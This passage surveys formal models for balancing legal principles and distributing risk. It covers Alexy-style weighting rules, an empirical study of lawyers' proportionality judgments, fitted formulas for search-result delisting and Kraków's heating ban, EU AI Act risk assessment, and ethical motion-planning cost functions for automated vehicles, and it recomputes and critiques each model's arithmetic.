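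| Rule | The action is obligatory if | Polarity monotony | Commensurate removal | Sensitivity | Union monotony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | the reasons for it have the greater sum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplicative | the reasons for it have the greater product | no | yes | no | no |
| Maximizing | the weightiest reason is for it | yes | no | no | yes |
| Threshold | the reasons for it have the greater sum, ignoring light ones | yes | yes | no | no |
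| Relative satisficing | the reasons for it weigh more than twice as much | yes | no | no | no |
| Absolute satisficing | the reasons for it weigh more than 100 | yes | no | yes | no |

The multiplicative rule does badly because multiplying by a weight below 1 makes the product smaller. If the reasons for an action have a product of 3, adding another supporting reason with a weight of 1/2 reduces it to 1.5, and the reasons against the action may then outweigh those for it. Alexy's extended formula avoids this because it adds the weights of different principles, so it belongs with the additive rule.

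The additive rule lacks union monotony because two sets of reasons can overlap. Suppose two reviewers both know of a privacy reason for delisting a report, with weight 3. Each also knows of a different reason against, with weight 2. Each reviewer concludes that the report should be delisted. When they pool what they know, the privacy reason counts only once, so the weights are 3 for delisting and 4 against, and the report stays. It is hard to see the lack of union monotony as a defect in this case.

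Under the additive rule, any additional weight, however small, is enough to break a tie. This sensitivity is why the requester's interest in a fresh start could break the delisting program's tie between privacy and access.

These results hold only if each reason has the same weight in every set of reasons. Without that assumption, Knoks and colleagues find that almost none of the rules has any of the properties. In Alexy's formula, the intensity of interference varies from case to case, so the results apply within a single case when someone adds a reason and leaves the other weights unchanged, but not across cases.

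They also examine neutrality, which requires the answer to flip when all the reasons for and against switch sides. Fixed weights alone don't make any of the six rules neutral, since a consideration could weigh more as a reason for an action than as a reason against it. They claim that all six are neutral once each consideration weighs the same either way. But absolute satisficing isn't neutral even then, because it ignores the reasons against. If the reasons on each side weigh 150, the action is obligatory both before and after the switch.

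The maximizing rule is the only one that needs just the order of the weights. Its weakness is that it compares only the strongest reason on each side, so if each side has one equally serious reason, the result is a tie even when one side also has ten moderate ones. A fairly simple repair, which the paper doesn't mention, could fix this: a program would first cancel pairs of equally weighty reasons on opposite sides, then follow the strongest reason left. This also needs only the order of the weights, and its four entries in the table are the same as the additive rule's.

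The repaired rule still lets one serious loss outweigh any number of moderate ones, while the additive rule on Alexy's values lets three moderate losses outweigh a serious one. The four properties don't determine which rule to use. Somebody has to judge how many moderate losses are as bad as a serious one, and a developer makes that judgment, knowingly or not, by setting the value of a serious loss at 4 instead of 3 or 9.

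### Three options instead of two

So far the decision-maker has had only two options, to act or to refrain. Xu (2024), in *法律权衡方法的形式理性* (roughly, "The formal rationality of legal balancing methods"), tests how the weight formula ranks three or more options. Xu uses tools from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective preference, but replaces the voters with legal principles. Each principle ranks the options by how well they serve it.

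Xu sets four requirements, adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow. The method should rank all the options without contradiction, and it should work for every possible combination of rankings by the principles. No single principle should always determine the result, and an option that ranks above another under every principle should also rank above it overall. For two principles, Xu proves that the formula meets the last two requirements. It can also compare any two options, but it can't always rank three consistently.

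Xu compares three abortion laws: a ban, permission subject only to medical limits, and permission that also requires a conscientious decision. The principle of protecting the embryo ranks the ban first and the two kinds of permission as equally bad. The principle of women's autonomy ranks the ban last and conscientious permission first, assuming that a considered decision is more autonomous. If the embryo's loss under either kind of permission is as grave as the loss of autonomy under the ban, the ban ties with both. But the two kinds of permission do not tie with each other. Conscientious permission ranks above simple permission because it is better for autonomy and equally bad for the embryo.

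A court that applied the whole proportionality test would not get this far, because simple permission would already fail at the necessity step. Conscientious permission protects the embryo equally well and, on Xu's assumption, serves autonomy better.

The problem remains in other cases, though, because the grades are coarse. Suppose a search engine can hide a result worldwide, hide it only in the requester's country, or keep it. Keeping the result causes a serious loss of privacy, and hiding it in one country causes a slightly smaller loss that is still graded serious. Hiding it worldwide causes a serious loss of public access, and hiding it in one country causes a moderate one. Hiding it worldwide then ties with both alternatives at 4/4, while hiding it in one country beats keeping it by 4/2. No option is better than another on both principles.

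A program that compares options in pairs and switches to the new one whenever there is a tie can end up with a worse option than it started with. If it starts with national delisting, it moves first to worldwide delisting and then to keeping the result. The contradiction disappears if one follows Alexy and reads a stalemate as permission to choose either option, not as a finding that the two are equally good. But the developers still have to make sure that such choices don't lead the program to an option that another one beats.

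### How consistently people assign the grades

All this assumes that the grades are right. With only two intensities and three grades, one side can be raised by a grade in six of the nine combinations, and doing so changes the verdict in four of those six. On Alexy's nine-grade scale, it changes the verdict in only 16 of 72 combinations, but people will presumably disagree by a grade more often when the grades are finer. Petersen doubts that even the order is always clear. He asks whether a film that ridicules a religious community is a modest or a severe impairment of religious freedom, and whether banning the film is a modest or a severe restriction of artistic freedom.

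*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports what the researchers describe as the first experiment on how legal experts judge proportionality. In June and July 2013 they surveyed 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics, about half of them law graduates studying for a master's degree. Each respondent read one of sixteen versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four goals, from punishing a past attack to preventing a severe one by killing senior operatives, with four levels of risk to rights. At the highest level, the targets were in a car in an urban area, with no mention of whether soldiers could arrest them. At the lowest, arrest was not feasible and the targets were on a motorcycle outside the city.

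The respondents answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan was effective, whether it infringed rights as little as possible, and whether its benefits were in proportion to the infringement. They then rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6. The experiment therefore measured verdicts, not the grades that go into Alexy's formula. The article does not report how often respondents who read the same version agreed.

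The respondents did react to some of the facts. Preventing an attack instead of punishing one raised the estimated probability of a favourable verdict by 20 percentage points, and moving the car out of the city raised it by almost 24. Ruling out arrest added nearly 14 points, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. The severity of the attack to be prevented made no detectable difference. This is a problem for using such judgments in a weight formula, because the importance of the aim should reflect severity. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the wording or the sample size may explain the result.

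They found no sign that the goal mattered more or less depending on the risk to rights, and they take this as consistent with an additive view of balancing. Alexy's quotient would produce the same pattern, because their statistical model uses the logarithm of the odds of a favourable verdict, and a quotient becomes a difference on a logarithmic scale.

Political views made a larger difference than any of the facts. With the other variables at their averages, the estimated probability of a favourable verdict was 91% for respondents who described themselves as hawks, 78% for those in the centre and 52% for doves. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign political views at random. Targeted killing is also an unusually divisive subject in Israel, so the gap may be smaller for subjects such as emission limits or search results.

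Breaking the judgment into steps did not reduce the influence of politics. When the researchers counted a plan as proportionate only if it passed all four questions, the estimated approval rate was 45%, compared with 76% on the balancing question alone and 80% on the overall rating. (The article gives the difference between 76% and 45% as 24 points, but it is 31.) But the association with political views was, if anything, slightly stronger for the full test than for the balancing question. A formula that requires six separate values may therefore make it easier to see where two people disagree without bringing them closer together.

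Hawks and doves did not differ detectably in how they responded to the changes in the plan. They differed mainly in their baseline judgments, as one would expect if they roughly agreed on the intensities but gave security and the right to life different abstract weights. This is only one possible explanation, because the experiment didn't measure abstract weights. If it is correct, developers who set a program's weights by averaging such experts' judgments will get weights that depend on which experts they invite. In this sample, 200 respondents were hawks or centrists and 127 were doves.

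## Programs that balance legal principles

Alexy can call his numbers illustrations because a judge does the balancing. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built models in which the numbers alone determine the result. Two of these models are specific enough that a reader can redo the arithmetic.

### Kraków's ban on coal and wood heating

In 2016 the regional parliament of Małopolska in Poland responded to severe air pollution in Kraków by banning heating with coal and wood. Opponents argued in court that the ban violated the constitutional protection of property, treated owners of coal heating unequally and was disproportionate. The parliament replied that the danger to health and the environment justified a total ban rather than milder measures such as special filters or better fuel. The courts upheld the ban.

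*Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of this dispute to show how a program could balance several principles. Each principle protects one value and sets a minimum level for it. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far it satisfies each value.

| Value | Minimum | No limits | Compulsory filters | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
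| Equal rights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Human health | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Natural environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The program first rejects every option that falls below any minimum. Unlimited burning fails on health and the environment, so the program rejects it, however well it protects property. The other two options pass, and the necessity test rules out neither, because filters are milder than the ban but protect health less well.

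A program for this step needs to follow the worked example, because the printed definition reverses the inequality and would reject both remaining options. Read strictly, the definitions also mean that no principle applies to unlimited burning, because each principle presupposes a local regulation and the formal description of that option doesn't include one.

To choose between the remaining options, the program calculates how far each value exceeds its minimum. If $d_k$ is this surplus for value $k$ and $n$ is the number of applicable principles, the score is

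$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_{10}(d_k + 0.01)$$

The logarithm makes the first gains above a minimum count for more than later ones. Araszkiewicz and colleagues compare this to buying a home, where going from 50 to 70 square metres changes daily life more than going from 220 to 240. They also want the program to distribute gains fairly, rather than push one value very high while the others barely clear their minimums. The 0.01 is needed because compulsory filters only just meet the minimum for the environment, so their gain above it is zero, and zero has no logarithm.

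| Value | Filters: surplus | Filters: logarithm | Ban: surplus | Ban: logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.2 | −0.68 | 0.1 | −0.96 |
| Equal rights | 0.2 | −0.68 | 0.1 | −0.96 |
| Human health | 0.1 | −0.96 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| Natural environment | 0.0 | −2.00 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| Sum before rounding | | −4.31 | | −2.93 |
| Average | | −1.08 | | −0.73 |

All the scores are negative, and the program chooses the ban because its score is closer to zero. The paper gives the scores as −1.44 for filters and −0.98 for the ban, because Araszkiewicz and colleagues divide by three although there are four principles. The mistake doesn't change the order here, since both sums are divided by the same number, but it could if a program compared options to which different numbers of principles apply.

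Adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the surpluses, so the model ranks options as Veel's bargaining method does, except where the added 0.01 changes the order.

### Moving the minimums

If the lawyers who set the minimums cared slightly more about property and slightly less about the environment, they might raise the minimum for property from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower the one for the environment from 0.5 to 0.4. Filters would then score about −0.89 and the ban about −0.96, so filters would win. Either change alone would leave the ban ahead.

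The total surplus is the same as before, 0.8 for the ban and 0.5 for filters, so a program that simply added the surpluses would still choose the ban. The logarithm reverses the result because the ban now only just meets the minimum for property. That is arguably what a fair distribution requires. But the size of the penalty depends on the 0.01, which is in the formula only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the constant is 0.1 instead, the ban wins again, by −0.60 to −0.65. (Araszkiewicz and colleagues say that a higher base for the logarithm would make the formula more non-linear. Changing the base only multiplies every score by the same number, so it never affects the ranking.)

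The formula is also very sensitive close to a minimum. With the original minimums, filters would be inadmissible if their level for the environment were 0.49 instead of 0.50. A level of 0.51 would raise their sum by 0.30, slightly more than the ban would gain if its level for property rose from 0.7 to 0.8. Probably no one can estimate protection of the environment to a hundredth.

The model has no separate abstract weights, so a minimum both excludes options and determines how much a further gain counts. A higher minimum leaves a smaller surplus, where the logarithm is steeper, so each further gain counts more. A lawyer therefore cannot give property more importance without ruling anything out.

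Laws don't state such minimums. Araszkiewicz and colleagues assume that lawyers can reconstruct them intuitively from knowledge and experience. To get numbers, they suggest that researchers could work backwards from past judgments, or expert lawyers could declare the numbers in advance. They say less about who would determine that a ban satisfies property to a level of exactly 0.7, although the result depends on these levels as much as on the minimums.

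Araszkiewicz and colleagues don't claim that the numbers are true. They use them to explain a decision by showing which values are compatible with it, and they accept that other numbers in the right range would do as well. The model's agreement with the Polish courts is therefore no evidence for it, since someone who knows the outcome can find numbers that produce it. A better test would be to see whether a single minimum for property fits many judgments. Araszkiewicz and colleagues plan to apply the model to larger sets of cases for a similar reason.

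### A formula for privacy and access

*Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing* (Zufall, Kimura and Peng, 2022) fits a formula to a lawyer's judgments on hypothetical cases. The model covers only the conflict between privacy and access to information in the delisting case. It produces an index $u$ between 0 and 1, where low values favour privacy and high values favour access. The program compares this index with a threshold, such as 0.5. A legal system that generally gives one of the two rights more weight can move the threshold, which then serves the same purpose as Alexy's abstract weights.

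Because a single index covers both rights, any gain for privacy is an equal loss for access. An index of 0.5 could describe a case in which both rights are seriously at stake or one in which hardly anything is. The index also cannot identify an option that is better for both, such as hiding a report only from name searches, so someone has to look for such options beforehand.

Zufall and colleagues use three criteria that are central to the case law:

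- The status $p$ measures how well known the person is, from 0.01 for someone publicly unknown to 0.5 for the mayor of Paris and 0.95 for the president of the United States.
- The sphere $s$ measures how public the kind of information is, from 0.05 for health data to 0.75 for professional misconduct and 0.95 for a major crime.
- The time $t$ is the number of years since the events.

They leave out other criteria they list, including whether the person is a minor, whether the information is accurate and how much risk publication poses to the person.

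All the data come from one fully qualified German lawyer, who assigned an outcome to each of the 150 combinations of five status levels, five spheres and six points in time. The lawyer based these on standards from case law. Health data, for instance, never got an outcome above 0.49, even for someone as well known as the American president. Zufall and colleagues acknowledge that another lawyer might have judged particular cases differently. They then chose the coefficients that bring the formula as close as possible to the lawyer's outcomes. Rounded to three decimals, and with $L$ for the natural logarithm of $t + 1$, the formula is

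$$u = \frac{-0.011p + 0.530s + 0.242p^2 + 0.296ps - 0.056s^2}{0.166L^2 - 0.212L + 1}$$

They tested the formula on a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The managing director of a large regional association had called in sick shortly before the press reported that the association had a deficit of nearly a million euros. He wanted search results about this delisted, and the court refused. With a status of 0.6, a sphere of 0.82 and six years, the index is 0.513, which favors access and matches the court's decision.

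The agreement is fragile. The events took place in 2011 and 2012, and the last court to examine the facts ruled in 2018, so one could also count seven years. The index would then be 0.488, and privacy would win. It would also win if the sphere had the scale's usual value for professional misconduct, 0.75, instead of the 0.82 that Zufall and colleagues chose because the conduct affected many people. When they tested the formula on outcomes left out of the fitting, its predictions differed from the lawyer's figures by 0.07 on average, more than five times the margin by which access won.

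A more basic problem is that the index in the fitted formula does not always fall over time. The Court of Justice allowed delisting because the public interest in information declines as the years pass, and the lawyer's outcomes follow this pattern. The index, however, rises for about the first eleven months and returns to its original level only after about two years and seven months. The denominator is below 1 during that period. For a person whom everyone knows and information that is completely public, the index after one year is 1.07, although it is not supposed to exceed 1.

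As time passes, the formula also reduces every index by the same proportion, about 31% after ten years, but the lawyer's own figures fall by different proportions. The outcome falls from 0.40 to 0 for the health data of someone like the American president, and from 0.65 to 0.35 for a major crime by a relatively unknown person. A formula in which time affects only a common denominator can't reproduce this difference.

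In the request to delist the ten-year-old report of a minor conviction, the requester is presumably unknown, so the status is 0.01. The scale has no value for a minor offence, but 0.75, the value for professional misconduct, seems reasonable. The numerator is about 0.37 and the denominator about 1.44, so the index is 0.25 and the program removes the link. Even with the value for a major crime, the index would be only 0.32. Alexy's formula produced a tie once the evidence for the harm was merely plausible, but this one gives a clear answer.

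Some of the program's answers look wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove a report of a major crime by an unknown person on the day the report appeared, because the index would be 0.46. It would also delist the ten-year-old minor conviction of a typical head of state, whose status is 0.75, but not an American president's. Status measures only how well known someone is, so a famous singer and a politician can have the same value, and the model doesn't account for whether the information matters for the person's public role.

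Zufall and colleagues present the model as a possible design that would need procedural safeguards. They argue, correctly, that a small formula is more transparent than a neural network trained on a huge dataset. For example, a reader can find the errors above with only a calculator.

### Balancing for one case or for many

Once Zufall and colleagues have fixed the coefficients and a threshold, their formula amounts to a large set of rules. In the managing director's case, it implies that the search engine must keep the results for about six and a half years and then remove them.

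Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, distinguish definitional from case-by-case balancing. In case-by-case balancing, a court decides only the conflict before it. In definitional balancing, it also states a rule for when the same solution applies in future. A court that delists the old conviction could hold only that privacy prevails in this case, or it could add that reports of minor convictions should disappear from name searches after seven years unless the person holds public office. A program could then apply that rule by subsumption.

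Definitional balancing helps lower courts, legislatures and programmers predict results. But the rule may fit badly when a case has a feature that nobody considered. Ferrigno and colleagues therefore combine it with defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In their example, a state agency wants to use facial recognition in public places. Privacy counts against it by default, and public safety can justify an exception. Evidence that the system discriminates against minorities can then defeat the exception. The program must encode which reason defeats which, but it doesn't need to express this in numbers.

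### Risks to fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights. Someone therefore has to judge how bad a loss of privacy or equality would be and whether a system's benefits justify it.

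In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as balancing in two steps. The first step weighs a system's possible harm to rights against its purpose. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but permits it for medical reasons, even though the interference with the employee's rights may be just as great. The second step weighs the reduction in risk against the burden that regulation places on companies and authorities. The legislature has already done much of this balancing by setting conditions for each risk category, which is known as definitional balancing.

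Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the EU AI Act's risk categories are too rigid because they depend mainly on a system's technology and broad area of use. They propose assessing concrete scenarios with a method from climate research, which considers the source of danger, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable the exposed people or things are, and what measures already exist against it. They would then use Alexy's proportionality test to weigh the values a system affects against the interference that safeguards cause. The result should show whether the system is in the right risk category. They also call the weight formula promising for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires certain organisations to carry out before they use a high-risk system.

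Suppose a requirement would seriously burden a small company and would prevent a moderate, certain harm to equal treatment. With equal abstract weights, Alexy's quotient is 4/2 = 2, so the requirement is disproportionate. But Novelli and colleagues also use the principle from British safety law that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. On the usual interpretation, a company may stop reducing a risk only when the extra sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. A quotient above 1 is then not enough to release the company from the requirement, and someone has to decide whether a quotient of 2 counts as grossly disproportionate.

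*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues against combining a system's effects on all rights into one score. Such a composite index is possible, but the law requires an assessor to consider each right independently. The paper therefore recommends a separate risk index for each right, based on likelihood and severity. Balancing comes afterwards to decide which interest prevails, and doesn't determine the size of the risk to each right. This doesn't rule out all formulas. The Kraków model, for example, checks each value against its own minimum before adding anything up, so a large gain for health can't make up for property protection below the minimum.

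Ferrigno and colleagues describe their method as qualitative, but it produces a combined score. For each scenario in which someone might use a system, an assessor ranks the affected rights and notes which ones the system promotes or sets back. If the system sets back the highest-ranked right, the method adopts the next one that it doesn't set back. A right in position $x$ of a ranking with $y$ rights gets $y/x$ points. Points for adopted rights count in the system's favor, and points for rights it sets back count against it.

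In one example, a developer trains a system on patients' data without consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second. Because the system sets back privacy, the method adopts public health. Public health adds 2/2 = 1 point, but the loss of privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2, so the scenario scores −1. With the opposite ranking, it would score +1. To minimise legal risk, a developer should keep the set of scenarios with the highest total score. If any other scenario has a positive score, the developer should therefore drop the pandemic one, even though the method adopted public health in it.

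The points also depend on the length of the list. If the assessor ranks a third right below the other two, the loss of privacy subtracts 3 points instead of 2, even if the system has no effect on the added right. As with Alexy's grades, the ranking doesn't determine how many points each position should get.

No publicly documented system seems to use any of these formulas for actual decisions. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the algorithms to future work. Araszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that their model could become part of an autonomous device's reward function, the score that a learning system is designed to maximise, but they haven't built such a device. The closest sign of practical interest is AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative*, which was inspired by the paper by Novelli and colleagues. It offers organisations that use AI a chance to reassess the risk level of their systems,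 which could reduce their regulatory burden.

An organisation with that prospect has a reason to choose numbers that make its system look safe, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". They point out that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk, while the Act lets providers argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice. If providers may also choose the method, they can get a system into a lower risk category without making it safer.

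## Risk formulas in automated driving

An automated vehicle distributes risk even when nothing goes wrong. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving closer to the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk of serious injury, while moving closer to the lorry raises the risk to the car's passengers, because the lorry is much heavier. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour the passengers, who are their customers.

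*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes a method, developed at the Technical University of Munich, for spreading risk more fairly among road users. Driving is a favourable case for formal weighting because cyclists and passengers both want to avoid getting hurt, whereas privacy and public access have no obvious common unit.

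### From a path to a risk

Ten times a second, the program generates possible paths for the next two seconds and calculates each road user's risk on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, $R = p \cdot H$. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is.

To estimate harm, the program first calculates how much a collision would change a person's velocity. If road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and collide at a relative speed $u$, which depends on their own speeds and the angle between their paths, the change for A is

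$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If a car of 1,425 kg hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A second formula, fitted to American accident data, converts a change in velocity into a probability of serious injury. It has one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, and it ignores age, gender and damage to property.

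These numbers have a more definite meaning than Alexy's 1, 2 and 4. A risk of 0.02 is roughly a 2% probability that the person will be in a collision and suffer a serious injury, so a risk of 0.04 is twice as large. However, all serious injuries count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave open whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so in principle a 3% risk of a broken thigh counts for more than a 2% risk of death.

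### Four principles in one cost function

The program then gives each path a cost that combines the risks to all $n$ road users:

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

Each $w$ is a weight, and each term represents an ethical principle:

- $J_B$ is the average risk. It represents the utilitarian aim of minimising total risk, which the Munich researchers call the Bayes principle.
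- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs. It represents equality.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. It represents the maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst-off and goes back to the philosopher John Rawls.
- $J_R$ is the sum of $r_i R_i$, where $r_i$ expresses how far person $i$ is responsible for the danger.

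Geisslinger uses invented cases to show why no single principle is enough. A car that only minimized average risk would expose one person to a 50% probability of maximal harm rather than two people to a 50% probability of a harm of 0.6. A car that only equalized risk would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% probability of slight harm to one of them. A car that only followed maximin would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% probability of maximal harm to each.

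The program subtracts the responsibility term from the average, so each person's risk is effectively multiplied by $(1 - r_i)$. With an $r_i$ of 0.25, a person's risk counts at three quarters of its full weight. The program works out where each road user could legally be, and treats a collision outside that area as that person's responsibility. Drivers also get a small $r_i$ whatever they do, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The researchers haven't settled how much a red-light violation should count, and they concede that the program can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

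The formula printed in the 2022 article omits the division by $n$ in this term and repeats $J_B$ where $J_R$ should be. If a programmer corrected only the repeated $J_B$, a person with an $r_i$ of 1/2 among three road users would have a weight of 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative, and the formula would reward steering towards them. The dissertation corrects both mistakes.

### Getting the weights from a survey

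The article does not prescribe weights and uses equal ones for its simulation. For his dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions, each offering two ways to distribute risk between two people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% probability of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% probability of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% probability of a harm of 1, the maximum.

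The average risk is 0.24 in both options. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.48 in option A and 0.08 in option B, while the greatest harm is 0.6 in A and 1 in B. Option A is therefore worse by 0.4 on equality and better by 0.4 on maximin, so anyone who chooses it gives maximin more weight than equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and nine answers usually leave only a small range of possible weights.

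After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 respondents remained. Their mean weights were 53.5% for average risk, 11.7% for equality and 34.7% for maximin. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The three principles describe most respondents' choices fairly well. But about 80% of the respondents were men, and most were young and German. Geisslinger also points out that averaging conflicting opinions produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

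The weights may also mean something different in the vehicle than they did in the survey. The survey used the greatest harm without an exponent, but real collision probabilities are tiny. With a probability of one in 100,000 and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.000005, and the maximin term would dominate it. The exponent $\gamma$ is meant to prevent this by shrinking the maximin term. If $\gamma$ were 10, a harm of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.001, and a weight of 34.7% would no longer express the trade-off that respondents made.

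The survey also included no question about how much safety should count against speed. In ordinary driving, the program adds the penalty for risk to other penalties, such as the one for driving slower than intended. Geisslinger set the relative weights of these penalties by experiment while tuning a basic planner, although the weights determine how much danger the vehicle may create to arrive on time.

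### The simulation

Geisslinger tested the algorithm with the survey weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. The table adds up the harm from all the resulting collisions. (The figures for other vehicles are the harm to all other road users minus the harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people.)

| Algorithm | Own vehicle | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
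|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined algorithm cuts harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from these road users to the automated vehicle. But harm to people in other vehicles rises by 1.07, more than the 0.51 increase for the automated vehicle's own passengers.

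The combination also improves little on average risk alone. The additional principles reduce harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 but increase total harm by 0.31, and with so few accidents, differences this small may be due to chance. Maximin by itself causes vulnerable road users more than three times as much harm as average risk does, probably because it allows likely collisions to avoid unlikely but worse ones.

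A limit on acceptable risk made a larger difference. The program rejects any path above the limit if another path stays below it. If every path exceeds the limit, the program ignores speed and comfort and minimises only the risk part of its formula. Philosophers call this kind of ordering lexical priority. Total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but only to 12.73 with a stricter limit of one in a million.

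The other road users in the simulation follow fixed routes and don't react, so a car may drive into the back of the automated vehicle. For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility term. In February 2023, TUM (2023) announced plans to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Two paths and one ratio

A smaller example with invented figures shows what the weights decide. Suppose three people are near the vehicle, which can take either of two paths:

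| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Path 2 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Path 2 has the lower total risk, and path 1 has the lower maximum. The maximum here is the greatest risk, whereas the Munich term uses the greatest harm regardless of probability. If the planner minimizes $a$ × total + $b$ × maximum, the sum is $0.06a + 0.02b$ for path 1 and $0.045a + 0.045b$ for path 2. Path 1 has the lower sum when $0.025b > 0.015a$, which means $b/a$ exceeds 0.6.

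One could find $b/a$ by asking people. If somebody thinks the paths are equally good once the single risk on path 2 falls to 0.04, their ratio is exactly 1. But this only measures that person's opinion, and someone else may reasonably ask why it should determine the risk they face.

Rawls's veil of ignorance might provide a justification. Suppose the three people must choose a path without knowing which of them they will be. Path 1 gives each of them a risk of 0.02. Path 2 gives each a one-in-three chance of facing a risk of 0.045, for an overall risk of 0.015. If they only want to avoid injury, they should choose path 2, and $b$ should be zero. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, but he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which affect people's whole lives. On the road, the risks may even out because the unlucky person changes from one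 journey to the next. If cyclists are always the unlucky ones, the risks don't even out, which is a good reason for a higher $b/a$. A program that plans two seconds ahead has too short a horizon to distinguish these cases.

The ratio also depends on how the terms are defined. The Munich formula uses the average risk instead of the total, so that the number of road users doesn't affect the range of the result. If the example also uses averages and $b/a$ is 0.1, path 2 has the lower score, 0.0195 against 0.022 for path 1. If the sensors then detect seven more people, none of whom is at any risk, the averages shrink but the maximums don't, and path 1 has the lower score, 0.008 against 0.009. It is hard to see why people who are at no risk should change the decision.

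### Ethical Valence Theory

Anyone who refuses to add up different people's risks would choose path 1 whatever the ratio. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) takes roughly this position. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the expected injury is worse. The vehicle compares individual claims without adding them. Unlike the Munich algorithm, the theory applies only in dilemmas, when every available action would harm someone or break a traffic rule.

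Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. One possible ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. A moral profile determines how the vehicle resolves conflicts between its passengers and everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, the vehicle protects the person with the highest valence unless its passengers would face a severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence would face a severe risk. A risk counts as severe above a certain change in velocity, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 metres per second in a frontal collision.

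Evans and colleagues work through a case in which the vehicle must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. They calculate harm as the change in velocity times a factor for vulnerability. They also allow for imprecise steering, so a vehicle that aims at the pedestrian has a 10% chance of hitting the car and a 10% chance of hitting the wall.

| Vehicle aims at | Passengers' expected harm at 15 m/s | Pedestrian's expected harm at 15 m/s | Passengers' expected harm at 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian's expected harm at 7.5 m/s |
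|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

At 15 metres per second, the altruistic vehicle runs over the young pedestrian, because hitting the wall would be severe for its passengers. The egoistic vehicle hits the wall, because hitting the pedestrian would be severe for someone with a higher valence. At half that speed, neither collision is severe, so the altruistic vehicle hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the pedestrian.

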